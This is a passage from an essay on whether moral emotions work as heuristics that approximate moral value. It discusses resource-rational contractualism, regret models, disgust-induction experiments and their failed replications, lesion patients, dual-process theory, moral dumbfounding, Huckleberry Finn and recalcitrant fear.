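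Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, add the cost of thinking. They propose choosing the method m that maximises

E[product of everyone's gains − cost of using m],

where E stands for the expected value. Stored rules cost least and are the least accurate. Imagining a negotiation costs more, and holding a real one costs more still. An emotional aversion to pushing people would fit naturally at the cheap end of this range, as a rule that someone applies without thinking about who would agree to what.

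Suppose that following the rule "split equally" takes 1 unit of effort and imagining a negotiation takes 10, and that effort is subtracted from the product of the gains. In the example above, both methods give a product of 50, so following the rule is better. Now suppose the first person has no use for more than two tokens. An equal split gives gains of 2 and 10 and a product of 20, or 19 after subtracting effort. A negotiation would give the first person two tokens and the second person eight, for gains of 2 and 16 and a product of 32. Subtracting effort leaves 22, so imagining the negotiation is better in this case.

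However, the formula's recommendation can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we may halve all the numbers for the first person's gains. This halves every product, so the largest remains the largest and Nash's solution is unchanged. But the two products above become 10 and 16, and subtracting the costs leaves 9 for the rule and 6 for the negotiation, so the formula now recommends the rule. To subtract the cost of thinking from a product of gains, we need a fixed scale for each person, and Nash's method was attractive partly because it did not need one. The 2025 paper presents the formula as only one way of making the theory precise, and another version might avoid this problem.

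Before deciding whether to imagine a negotiation, a person also has to estimate what she would learn from it, and making that estimate takes effort too. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are filling in details of this kind in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, where they work toward a probabilistic model of imagined negotiation. The choice of contractualism as the target is also open to dispute. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier contrast it with global consequentialism, which judges rules and motives as well as acts by their effects. Global consequentialism can be combined with the same ideas about limited thinking.

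### Regret on a social network

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) goes furthest in measuring moral error. It assumes that every course of action has a true moral value, which is the sum of welfare over all future time, with later moments given less weight. Real agents simplify by limiting breadth, treating different people as one group, and depth, looking only a certain number of steps ahead. Breadth and depth both take effort, so an agent with a fixed budget who considers more people cannot look as far ahead. The framework measures an agent's error as regret, which is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the one she chooses.

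The example is a small social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads. Welfare is negative in this model because it measures the harm done by polarisation and disagreement, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Also sanction the connector |
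|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector because this quickly cuts the extremists off from the moderates. If she looked further ahead, she would see the connector's resentment reach everyone. Her regret is about 0.322. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists has the same regret however far ahead she looks, because she cannot sanction one without the other.

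Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as different ways of saving computation. Virtue ethics, for instance, becomes a policy learned from experience that does not look ahead. This policy is the framework's nearest equivalent to a moral emotion, and it closely resembles Cushman's stored values. But the regret figure is precise because the researchers stipulated what is true. They chose how much disagreement matters compared with polarisation, and someone who valued free speech for its own sake would use a different function and might get a different answer. They say they are not defending any particular values. We can use their framework to measure how badly a shortcut does once we have settled what it should achieve.

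### Target, trigger and error

To show that an emotion approximates moral value, the reply needs a definition of the value being approximated, a mapping from situations to feelings, and a measure of how much the feelings differ from that value. Different models supply different parts.

| Model | Target | Mapping from situation to feeling | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szigeti's heuristics theory | Assumes that there are values to detect | Names the feelings but gives no rule for producing them | None in numbers; compares feelings with other evidence |
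| Learned values (Cushman, Crockett) | Average past reward | The update rule, once something has classified the act | Prediction error |
| OCC in logic | None | Supplies it, given beliefs and what pleases the person | None |
| Mikhail's moral grammar | People's intuitive verdicts | Leads to a verdict, not a feeling | Mismatch with those verdicts |
| Resource-rational contractualism | Supplies one, the ideal bargain | None specific to feelings | Mutual benefit lost |
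| Bounded Morality | Assumes a true value function | None | Regret |

The learning model has a target, a rule and an error, but its error does not measure whether a feeling is morally mistaken. A child whose parents punished her ten times for telling the truth would store a value of −0.97 for honesty. Her prediction error would be close to zero, because she would expect almost exactly the punishment she got. Most people would still say that her feelings about honesty were badly mistaken. The update rule fits feelings to rewards and punishments, so it fits them to moral value only if those rewards and punishments are roughly right.

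The psychologist James Blair suggests that most people find the sight of someone crying or in pain unpleasant without having to learn to. Cushman takes up this suggestion, which could close part of this gap. If Blair is right, part of the punishment for hitting someone comes from the victim's distress, regardless of what the parents disapprove of. The stored value of a type of act would then tend toward the average distress it causes, and we could measure a feeling's error in a particular case by comparing that average with the distress the act causes in that case.

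Such a feeling would be a real approximation, and it may be a good one for hitting and pushing. It fits the skylight story less well, because J. was cheerful enough when he said he could not afford the diving course, and nobody cried. Readers who dislike the neighbour seem to be reacting to how little J. got for a day's work. Their feeling is more naturally understood as approximating a bargain than an amount of distress, since J. would surely have insisted on lunch if the two men had negotiated beforehand.

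## Experiments on emotion, intuition and moral judgment

If readers' dislike of J.'s neighbour approximates the bargain that the two men would have struck, the dislike must help to produce the verdict that he behaved badly. But readers might instead work out first, quickly and without noticing, that J. got too little for his day's work, and dislike the neighbour as a result. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, separate three claims about what comes first: emotions may follow from moral judgments, they may amplify them, so that a wrong act seems worse, or they may moralise, making an act seem wrong that would otherwise have seemed innocent. Almost everyone accepts the first claim, but it doesn't help the heuristics reply, which needs the feeling to come before the verdict. An emotivist who thinks that judging an act wrong simply is having a feeling about it needs something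 close to the third.

### Bad smells and bitter drinks

To test the stronger claims, experimenters need a feeling that has nothing to do with the act being judged. Anger is unsuitable because someone angry about a theft usually already thinks the theft unjustified. Disgust is better because a smell unrelated to the act can cause it.

In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing and judged the same behaviour more harshly when the story contained their word. In another story, which described no wrongdoing, a student council representative named Dan picked discussion topics that would interest both students and professors. Some participants who felt the pang still found fault with him, and one said he seemed to be up to something, but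 the average rating stayed near the "not at all wrong" end of the scale.

Simone Schnall and colleagues reported similar effects in 2008, using "fart spray", a filthy desk and a film scene of a man searching a revolting toilet. With the desk and the film, the effect appeared only in people who pay close attention to their own bodily states.

A bitter drink produced one of the largest effects. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and the philosopher Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge six characters, including a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. The tonic drinkers were harsher than the water drinkers by 1.09 standard deviations, a measure psychologists call *d*. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen tonic drinker would be harsher than a randomly chosen water drinker about 78% of the time.

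Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments of this kind, including many unpublished ones. The average *d* was 0.11. By the same calculation, the disgusted person would be the harsher of the two about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An experimenter would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and the original tonic group had 15. Even 0.11 may be too high, because some ways of inducing disgust may also provoke moral disapproval before the test begins. A participant at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, and someone who watches a drug addict search a toilet may disapprove of the addict.

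A later meta-analysis by Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, had a different result, with an estimated effect of 0.30 for induced disgust on a measure very close to *d*.

| Experiments included | Number | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin, all | 50 | 0.11 |
| Landy and Goodwin, published | 31 | 0.17 |
| Landy and Goodwin, unpublished | 19 | 0.03 |
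| Landy and Goodwin, published, with a correction for missing studies | 31 | −0.01 |
| Salvo and colleagues, induced disgust | 61 | 0.30 |

Salvo and colleagues used only peer-reviewed work, which tends to favour positive results, though their own tests found little sign of this bias. That choice cannot explain the whole gap, since the published studies in Landy and Goodwin's analysis averaged only 0.17. Salvo and colleagues also counted a wider range of outcomes, such as attitudes to religion and willingness to trust others. Their results varied so much from study to study that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one method. Disgusting tastes, smells, sounds and sights had an effect of 0.41, while washing and other reminders of cleanliness had none.

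Directly repeating one experiment avoids most of these problems, and Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) repeated the tonic experiment in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Eleven teams in the United States and Europe fixed their methods in advance and tested 1,137 people. People rated the tonic 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, so it had the intended effect. On a 100-point scale of wrongness, however, the tonic drinkers' ratings averaged 70.7, the water drinkers' 68.9 and the punch drinkers' 71.3. Since sweet punch made people at least as harsh as the tonic did, disgust is a poor explanation of the small difference between tonic and water. The same was true of participants who had not guessed the study's purpose, who averaged 72.4 after the tonic, 72.2 after punch and 67.9 after water.

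Other large studies had similar results. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports that disgust had no direct effect in two samples totalling 1,412 people, even among those sensitive to their bodily states. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports experiments with 87 and 510 people that specifically tested the moralising claim. The results favoured disgust having no effect on judgments of either innocent or wrong acts. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025), about 200 people judged someone who went to a crowded festival while ill. Whether the description made this harmful accounted for 34% of the variation in their moral ratings, and whether it made the illness disgusting accounted for 0.2%.

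The newest positive result fits the theory badly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 Chinese students judge the same six acts three times, while smelling fish, strawberry or plain water. The students condemned cruelty, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more severely when smelling fish than when smelling strawberry. Their judgments of impure acts, such as drinking urine, did not change. Psychologists who link disgust to morality usually expect the opposite, because they think disgust evolved to keep people away from contamination.

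People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.23 between the two across samples totalling 72,443 people. But we cannot tell from a correlation which trait influences the other, and political conservatism may contribute to both.

It therefore seems very unlikely that a passing feeling alone is enough to make people think an act wrong. This should worry few non-cognitivists, because nausea from a drink is different from disapproval of a politician, and an emotivist can say that only feelings about the politician count.

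The heuristics reply depends more on these results. If people treat their feelings as evidence that something is wrong, as Szigeti suggests, then a feeling with an unrelated cause should mislead them. Perhaps people notice that the drink caused the feeling and discount it. Schnall and colleagues offered a similar explanation when they found that putting a hand into something slimy had no effect. But it would be odd for this to explain the results for a bitter tonic, which is just as hard to ignore and had seemed to have one of the strongest effects. Cushman's version avoids the difficulty because it treats a person's aversion to pushing people as a value attached to pushing, which should not change with the smell of the room.

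### Patients who feel little guilt

Researchers can also study what emotion contributes by testing people who have lost some of it. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps produce the bodily responses involved in emotion. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports tests of six adults with damage on both sides of this region. All six had normal moods and mostly normal intelligence. But none showed a normal change in the skin's electrical conductance when viewing disturbing pictures, and a clinician rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

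The patients, 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain answered 50 questions about what they would do. The groups gave similar answers on everyday choices and on dilemmas like the switch. They differed on "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, but only on the 13 that divided healthy people, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a group. The patients' odds of saying yes to these were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. At that ratio, if a third of healthy people would smother the baby, about 70% of such patients would.

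Every patient said no in the other eight personal dilemmas, including one about whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it. Healthy people had rated these acts as emotionally charged as those in the 13 divisive dilemmas, so the patients rejected acts that most people find very upsetting, although they were probably much less upset themselves. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, one against harming people and another in favour of saving as many as possible. When only the first rule applied, following it led to the usual answer. When the rules conflicted, the patients lacked the feeling that helped healthy people decide between them.

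That is a sensible explanation, but the damage affects more than feeling. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* reviews evidence that such patients also have trouble working out what other people think and seeing things from their point of view. Avramova and Inbar suggest that the patients may have failed to see how their answers would strike others. The word "utilitarian" is misleading if it suggests unusual concern for the five people on the track. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients with damage in this region were less willing than other people to squeeze a handle hard in order to earn money for somebody else.

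Patients with more widespread brain damage may also judge the easy cases differently from healthy people. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* reports on 13 people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal and temporal lobes. They accepted harmful acts more often than healthy people did, even when there was little reason for the acts, and this was related to their scores on a test of reading emotion in faces. But dementia damages so many other abilities that it is difficult to attribute these judgments to any one loss.

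The age at injury also seems to matter. Koenigs's patients had all grown up with normal emotions and were injured as adults. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared such people with a small group who had suffered similar injuries in childhood. Those injured early were more willing to approve of harming others for selfish ends, which Koenigs's patients had uniformly rejected. People may need feelings to learn that acts such as abandoning a baby are wrong, but not to remember it later.

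### Prinz and May

Prinz, one of the three experimenters in the bitter tonic study, had argued in 2006 that ordinary moral judgments are "emotional in nature". He developed the view in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). For Prinz, someone who thinks stealing is wrong has a sentiment about it, a lasting disposition to feel angry when others steal and guilty when she steals herself. He thinks emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. He also thinks moral judgments can be true or false, depending on the sentiments of whoever makes them, so he is not a non-cognitivist. A non-cognitivist could accept his psychology but reject this view of truth.

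In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, May (2018) argues that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning, and that feelings are either effects of this reasoning or aids to it. By "reasoning" he means forming new beliefs on the basis of old ones, consciously or not. For example, an employee might notice that her boss is behaving a little oddly and suddenly conclude that she is about to lose her job. A moral verdict reached this way, without conscious steps, would count as an intuition, but May thinks it would still be the product of inference.

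May cites evidence that moral verdicts depend on the considerations one would expect a reasoner to use. People condemn a woman who puts poison in a colleague's coffee much more if she knew it was poison than if she thought it was sugar. They judge killing an enemy worse than letting him die. In a study that Landy and Goodwin describe, Edward Royzman and colleagues asked about a person who could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' views on what the person should do depended mainly on which choice they believed would cause less harm. Their levels of disgust and sympathy predicted their answers less well.

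This is good evidence that people process some facts before they reach a verdict, but Prinz need not deny that, because emotions respond to facts too. Avramova and Inbar cite studies in which people became less angry on learning that someone had broken a rule unknowingly. People might judge the poisoner who meant to use sugar less harshly because they are less angry with her, and they might be less angry because they have unconsciously taken her intention into account. The dispute is then only about whether the inference leads to the verdict directly or by way of anger.

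Koenigs's patients provide the best evidence on that last step. It favours May, because they condemned eight upsetting acts with much less feeling than usual. Prinz could reply in two ways. First, the patients had lost much of their guilt and empathy but kept their anger. In a bargaining game, they rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people did, even though this left both players with nothing. So they might still have been angry at the thought of abandoning a baby. Second, a sentiment is a disposition, so a person can have one without feeling anything at the moment, just as someone can be afraid of flying while sitting in the garden.

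The second reply protects the theory but weakens the evidence for it. If a person can judge that stealing is wrong without feeling anything, experiments using brain scans and disgusting smells, which concern what people feel at the moment, have little bearing on whether the judgment is a sentiment. May's conclusion is also narrower than it might sound, because he allows that people may need emotions to develop normally as moral judges and to act on their judgments. Antonio Damasio, one of Koenigs's co-authors, told Science News for *Feeling Right from Wrong* that people can judge a dilemma by reason alone, emotion alone or a mixture of the two.

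This result counts against the simplest form of emotivism, which holds that to judge an act wrong is to have a certain feeling about it. If that were true, people with little feeling should make few such judgments, but the patients made the usual ones about all eight acts. Ayer's view is harder to refute because it concerns what moral words express, and a person can use words that express a feeling without having it, as when a bored official says he is sorry for the delay.

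Expressivists who identify moral judgments with settled attitudes are in a stronger position. On Gibbard's account, a patient who judges it wrong to abandon a baby plans to feel guilty if he does so. He might accept such a plan even if his injury would prevent him from carrying it out. But a settled attitude must still be for or against something, and it should presumably affect what a person does. If the patients who would not squeeze the handle for a stranger agreed that people ought to help strangers, an expressivist would have to say how weak an attitude can be and still count as a moral judgment.

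### Is the intuitive verdict the fast one?

Dual-process theory holds that people refuse to push the man because of fast emotion and approve of pushing him through slow deliberation. It began with a brain-imaging study that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001. They scanned two groups of nine people as they considered 60 dilemmas. Personal dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas linked to emotion, while impersonal ones like the switch produced more in areas linked to working memory. People also seemed to take especially long when they approved of a personal harm, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

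Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that these scans compared brain activity between dilemmas, not between answers. The scans showed that people's brains respond differently to the footbridge and switch dilemmas, but not that people who would push the man use a different process from those who would not. Greene and colleagues did compare answers in a 2004 study of 41 people. In hard personal dilemmas, they found more activity in areas linked to cognitive control when people approved of the harm.

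In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the original response times and found that the reported pattern depended on a few acts that nearly everyone rejects at once, such as hiring someone to rape one's wife in order to comfort her afterwards. The pattern disappeared when they excluded those items.

Quinlan and Cohen also object to inferring a person's method of judgment from her answer. If half of a group would pull the switch, researchers often conclude that half reasoned about consequences and half obeyed a prohibition. But everyone might have been guessing, or everyone might have tried to work out the best result and half of them made a mistake. Some might have used neither method and asked what a decent person would do. Researchers can tell which method produced an answer only if they assume that there are just two methods, that each always recommends the same act, and that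 nobody applies either of them badly. Quinlan and Cohen add that experiments analysed on these assumptions cannot also test them.

Interfering with deliberation should be a better test, because it changes the process directly. In 2008 Greene and colleagues had 82 students judge dilemmas while they watched a stream of digits and pressed a button at every 5. The extra task slowed approvals of harm by about three-quarters of a second and did not slow refusals. That fits the theory, but students approved of the harm about 60% of the time with or without the digits. If approval depended on an effortful process that the digits disrupted, one would expect at least some students to refuse instead.

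Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig did find a change in verdicts in *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011). They gave some participants eight seconds to answer and others three minutes. Those with eight seconds refused more often, though only in some high-conflict personal dilemmas. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016). More than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged four trolley-type dilemmas, some under time pressure and some while remembering other information. Neither the time pressure nor the memory task affected their verdicts. The larger study deserves more weight, although it used few dilemmas and could have missed an effect that occurs only in certain ones.

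Even a reliable difference in speed would be hard to interpret, because people take longer over any choice when the options seem nearly equal. Someone strongly inclined to save the most lives may take a long time to reject a harmful act that would do so. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay allowed for this in a 2017 analysis of 26 data sets. They estimated how inclined each person was to approve of harm for a greater good, and how strongly each dilemma discouraged it. When the two balanced, so that either answer was equally likely, people took no longer to approve than to refuse.

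In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer each dilemma twice. People had to give the first answer very quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity for anything else. They could then think for as long as they liked before answering again. The theory implies that people who end up favouring the greater number should often reject that choice at first and then correct themselves. In four studies, more than 70% of those who finally favoured the greater number had already done so in their first answer.

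A few seconds is long enough to compare one death with five, as a defender of the theory could point out, but this means that approving of the harm does not require slow deliberation, contrary to the theory. Bago and De Neys conclude that people often have an intuition for each answer, and that the stronger one usually determines which answer they give.

The slow answer does not always favour the best result either. Guy Kahane and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that most people find it obvious that they should tell a harmless lie to spare somebody pain, so a person who insists on the rule against lying has to resist an intuition. Their scans suggested that some of the brain activity credited to the two kinds of moral answer had more to do with whether an answer was intuitive than with whether it followed a rule or favoured the best result.

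Contrasting fast feelings with slow calculations therefore does little to support the claim that moral emotions are heuristics. People can make an exact comparison at a glance, such as seeing that five is more than one, but may need an evening to discover how they feel about a friend's behaviour. Supporting the claim requires evidence that people ignore something relevant, or respond to something irrelevant, in the way that a particular shortcut would make them.

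In 2009 Greene and colleagues varied the footbridge version of the trolley problem and found that people object more when the killer uses his own muscular force, whether he pushes the man with his hands or with a pole, than when he pulls a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Bago and a large international team repeated the experiment with 27,502 people in 45 countries for a 2022 paper, *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*. Muscular force made a difference in all three broad cultural groups. In Western countries, it mattered more when the killer used the victim as a means of stopping the trolley, but the results for the other two groups were unclear on that point.

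Few moral theories treat muscular force as morally relevant. A learned aversion to hitting and shoving would explain the effect well, because most harm that people do with their own hands involves muscular force and hardly any involves a trapdoor. This pattern is much better evidence for a shortcut than a difference of a second or two would be. But the aversion would explain only the part of people's reluctance that changes with the method. Many people also object to using the trapdoor, and they may have a reason for that objection.

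### Verdicts without reasons

People sometimes cannot give a reason for their moral judgments. In an unpublished manuscript from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described interviews with about 30 students. In one story they discussed, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said that this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that neither occurred in the story. Many gave up one reason after another, admitted that they could not explain their judgment and still said it was wrong. Haidt and his co-authors called this moral dumbfounding. It happened less when the students discussed Heinz, the man who considers stealing a drug for his wife.

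Haidt took such cases to show that intuition produces the verdict and that people mostly use reasoning to defend it afterwards, as a lawyer would. Those who doubt that moral judgment can be codified may also be tempted to infer that if the students had no principle in mind, there was none to find.

Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that most people do have reasons, but the interviewer refuses to accept them. In three studies, they found that participants tended not to believe the sex was harmless, despite what the story said. Others thought incest is wrong whether or not it harms anyone, which is still a reason, though not an argument. After the researchers excluded everyone with either kind of reason, almost nobody in a sample of 53 still counted as dumbfounded.

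The philosopher Peter Railton defended the students in a similar way in 2014, with a story about a brother and sister who play Russian roulette for fun. Neither gets hurt, and both are glad they did it. It is easy to explain why that was wrong, because they could have died. Julie and Mark also took a serious risk with their relationship, without knowing how it would turn out. A student who felt this but could not put it into words would still have had a good intuition. On Railton's view, feelings are often well-trained estimates of risk and value, which is close to what the heuristics reply requires.

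Cillian McHugh and colleagues doubted that ticking a reason on a list shows that a person's verdict depends on it. In *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), they counted participants as having a harm-based reason only if they mentioned harm unprompted, agreed with the reason when they saw it stated, and applied it consistently to other cases, such as boxing and contact sports. Few people met all three conditions, and some of the rest admitted that they had no reason. McHugh and others later reported dumbfounding in China, India and the Middle East as well, so it does not seem to be limited to American students.

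The test of consistency may be too strict. A woman who condemns Julie and Mark for risking harm but does not object to boxing might think that boxers accept their risks in a way that siblings cannot, or that the value of sport justifies its dangers. If Dancy is right that a consideration can count in one case and not in another, people with reasons ought to answer this way. But McHugh's results make it implausible that most participants were applying a simple rule against risky behaviour.

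May accepts that some people are dumbfounded but denies that this matters much. In his view, they reach the verdict by unconscious inference and then consciously reason to find the grounds, sometimes without success. He compares them to native speakers who know that a sentence is ungrammatical but cannot say what is wrong with it. The comparison is fair in that people do follow rules they cannot state, such as those for the order of adjectives. But it does not show that the students had a reason, and an interview cannot determine whether they did, because it records only what people are able to report.

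Researchers can learn more by changing the story. In a study that Avramova and Inbar describe, Royzman and colleagues compared sex between a brother and sister with sex between two unrelated people who had grown up together. Readers found the siblings' behaviour more wrong, and more of them reported nausea or a loss of appetite. A researcher can tell from their answers alone that their verdicts depended on whether the couple were related by blood, even if no reader could have named that as a reason.

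## Cases of conflict: when feeling and explicit reasoning disagree

The students who condemned Julie and Mark had no argument for their feeling, but other people have a feeling that opposes an argument they have, or think they have. The rejoinder to the heuristics reply relies on such conflicts, because it seems odd for an approximation to persist after someone has worked out the answer. But whether the feeling or the argument is mistaken depends on what each is supposed to get right, which is much clearer for fear of flying than for sympathy with a runaway slave.

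### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up in a slave-owning town, and he comes to believe that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He reasons that she has never harmed him, so he ought to give Jim up. He paddles off to do it, but when he meets two slave hunters, he finds that he can't. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, and keeps them away by pretending that the man is his father and has smallpox.

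Jonathan Bennett introduced the episode to philosophers in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). He saw it as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, which he regarded as "just a feeling" and not a judgment about what one ought to do. His other example was Heinrich Himmler. Bennett thought that Himmler kept his human sympathies but acted against them, and got stomach pains as a result. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, shows that this account is historically wrong. In the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler told his listeners to be decent to people of their own blood and to nobody else. Himmler had also discussed his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before he murdered anyone.

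Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder called Huck's act "inverse akrasia" in 1999. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgment, which usually means doing something worse, but Huck does something better. They add that he responds to real moral reasons without realising it. Holton compares this to blindsight, in which people respond to objects they say they cannot see.

Holton doubts that Huck is like this. For a reading tour that began in 1895, Twain revised the episode so that Huck, on his way to betray Jim, "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If so, he has no settled judgment to act against when he lies. Afterwards he realises that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. In a passage Twain wrote for the South African part of the tour, Huck loses his temper with his conscience for tormenting him whatever he does. Holton infers that Huck must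 already recognise the promptings of his sympathy as moral, since otherwise betraying Jim would not trouble his conscience.

But Twain added these lines about ten years after the novel, and in the published text Huck says that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong. Holton suggests that "wrong" here may mean only what Huck's conscience calls wrong. That is possible, but the novel alone doesn't settle it. Arpaly says her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. She also has other examples, such as a young admirer of Ayn Rand who believes in selfishness but is not selfish, and such people surely exist.

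Bennett reads Huck's case as one in which a feeling defeats an argument. Holton reads Huck as torn between two moral outlooks, one from his town and one from his friendship with Jim. On both readings, the verdict Huck could argue for was the worse one, so his sympathy can hardly have been a rough attempt to reach that verdict.

### Fear of flying

In *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, Majeed begins with someone who fears flying despite judging it safe. Philosophers first used such cases against the theory that emotions are judgments. If fearing the flight is judging it dangerous, the passenger judges it both dangerous and safe, but she seems less confused than someone who holds contradictory judgments.

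An alternative theory treats fear as a kind of perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we measure them. Nobody is irrational for seeing them that way. But the passenger seems to be making a mistake, since she ought either to calm down or to change her mind about the danger. In a passage Majeed quotes, Michael Brady presents this as a dilemma. The judgment theory attributes too much irrationality to the passenger, and simple versions of the theories that replaced it attribute too little.

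Brady's own answer is that fear inclines the passenger to accept a view of the flight she has already rejected, and keeps her listening for changes in the engine noise, which wastes attention on a question she has settled. Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, objects that the Müller-Lyer lines also incline people to believe something false, and that wasting attention is impractical, not inconsistent. Brady's partial reply is that fear, unlike a known illusion, holds our attention against our will. That difference seems real, but the passenger's fault is still a kind of inefficiency.

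Benbaji (2013), in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, compares recalcitrant emotions to weakness of will instead of to illusions. Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child, is afraid of Fido, a puppy she knows is harmless. A man who has another drink against his better judgment acts for a reason, such as the taste, but that reason is weaker than his reasons not to drink. Benbaji thinks Jane's fear similarly responds to weaker reasons, so it is irrational without being contradictory.

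Grzankowski offers a simpler account. Fear is fitting only if its object is dangerous, and a judgment is correct only if it is true. If Fido is dangerous, Jane's judgment that he is harmless is false, and if he is harmless, her fear is unfitting. Her fear and her judgment conflict because they can't both be right. This account doesn't treat fear as a weak sort of judgment, so it allows an emotion to conflict with explicit reasoning even if the two are very different states.

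These cases fit the earlier point that an approximation can persist even when we have a better answer. Our visual impression of length is surely an approximation, and measuring with a ruler does not change it. If feelings are learned values, as Cushman and Crockett propose, we should expect them to persist. Reading accident statistics brings no reward or punishment, so it need not change the stored value of flying. A series of calm flights would change it, but a person too frightened to fly never has them.

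Pendoley, in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, argues that emotions usually change when our beliefs do, and that beliefs are sometimes just as stubborn. In a 1980 study she cites, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people case histories suggesting that a taste for risk makes someone a better or a worse firefighter. They then revealed that they had invented the cases, but many participants still believed in the connection. If conclusions can outlast the evidence for them, a persistent feeling may still have come from a calculation.

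Majeed warns that philosophers confuse emotions that conflict with a judgment with emotions that occur without one. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux described a fast route to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, that bypasses the cortex. A walker may therefore recoil from a snake before she has consciously seen it. If she has not made a judgment about the snake, her fear does not conflict with one. Only emotions that conflict with a judgment can support the rejoinder, so there are somewhat fewer examples of them than it seems.

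We do not have to decide whether the passenger's fear or reasoning deserves more authority, because records of how often planes crash count against the fear. Huck's case is harder in this respect because there are no such records to check his feeling against.

### The convert and the lost puppies

In the LessWrong post *A Sketch of an Anti-Realist Metaethics*, Jack (2011) restated non-cognitivism in the language of decision theory. Jack proposed that moral statements express the speaker's utility function, as "Mmmm chocolate!" expresses a taste. On this account, emotion is how a utility function feels from the inside. The function takes a person's beliefs as input, and its moral part produces a reaction that the person mistakes for a fact about the world.

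Wei Dai, another contributor, objected in a comment that people can reflect on their emotions, and that conscious deliberation sometimes overrides them or even changes how they work. This could not happen if emotions directly expressed a person's utility function, because a utility function already ranks all the options and nothing else could overrule it.

Jack replied that deliberation probably changes only the beliefs that go into the function. Someone who learns that a charity wastes its money will feel differently about the charity, though her values have not changed. If a person's morality changes when the facts have not, Jack thought we should suspect that the cause was internal, such as a change in hormones, and that the person invented the argument afterwards.

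Jack asked for an example, and Wei Dai quoted someone who had stopped giving to charities that seemed closer to "rescuing lost puppies". This person had also given up volunteering to earn money to donate, and was now struggling with procrastination and rebellion. Wei Dai took this person to have converted to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, and presumed that the warm feelings for the old causes had survived. The person did not quite say so in the quoted lines, though the struggle suggests it. Jack answered that people very rarely change their behaviour when they adopt a moral theory, and that they usually choose one that explains the feelings they already have.

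Jack's first reply covers many conversions, because arguments for utilitarianism often include surprising facts about how much good a donation can do. But on his own model, new beliefs should change the convert's feelings as well as his decision. Once he believes his money does far more good elsewhere, the puppies should lose their appeal. If they still appeal to him, something in him disagrees with his emotions, and the model does not account for it.

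Similarly, a contributor called torekp pointed out that some people think their morality moves them too little, and others that it moves them too much. A person whose moral beliefs merely echoed her present emotions could not make either complaint. Jack answered that other motives can compete with moral ones. This explains why someone might fall short of her morality, but it is less clear how it explains the complaint that morality moves her too much.

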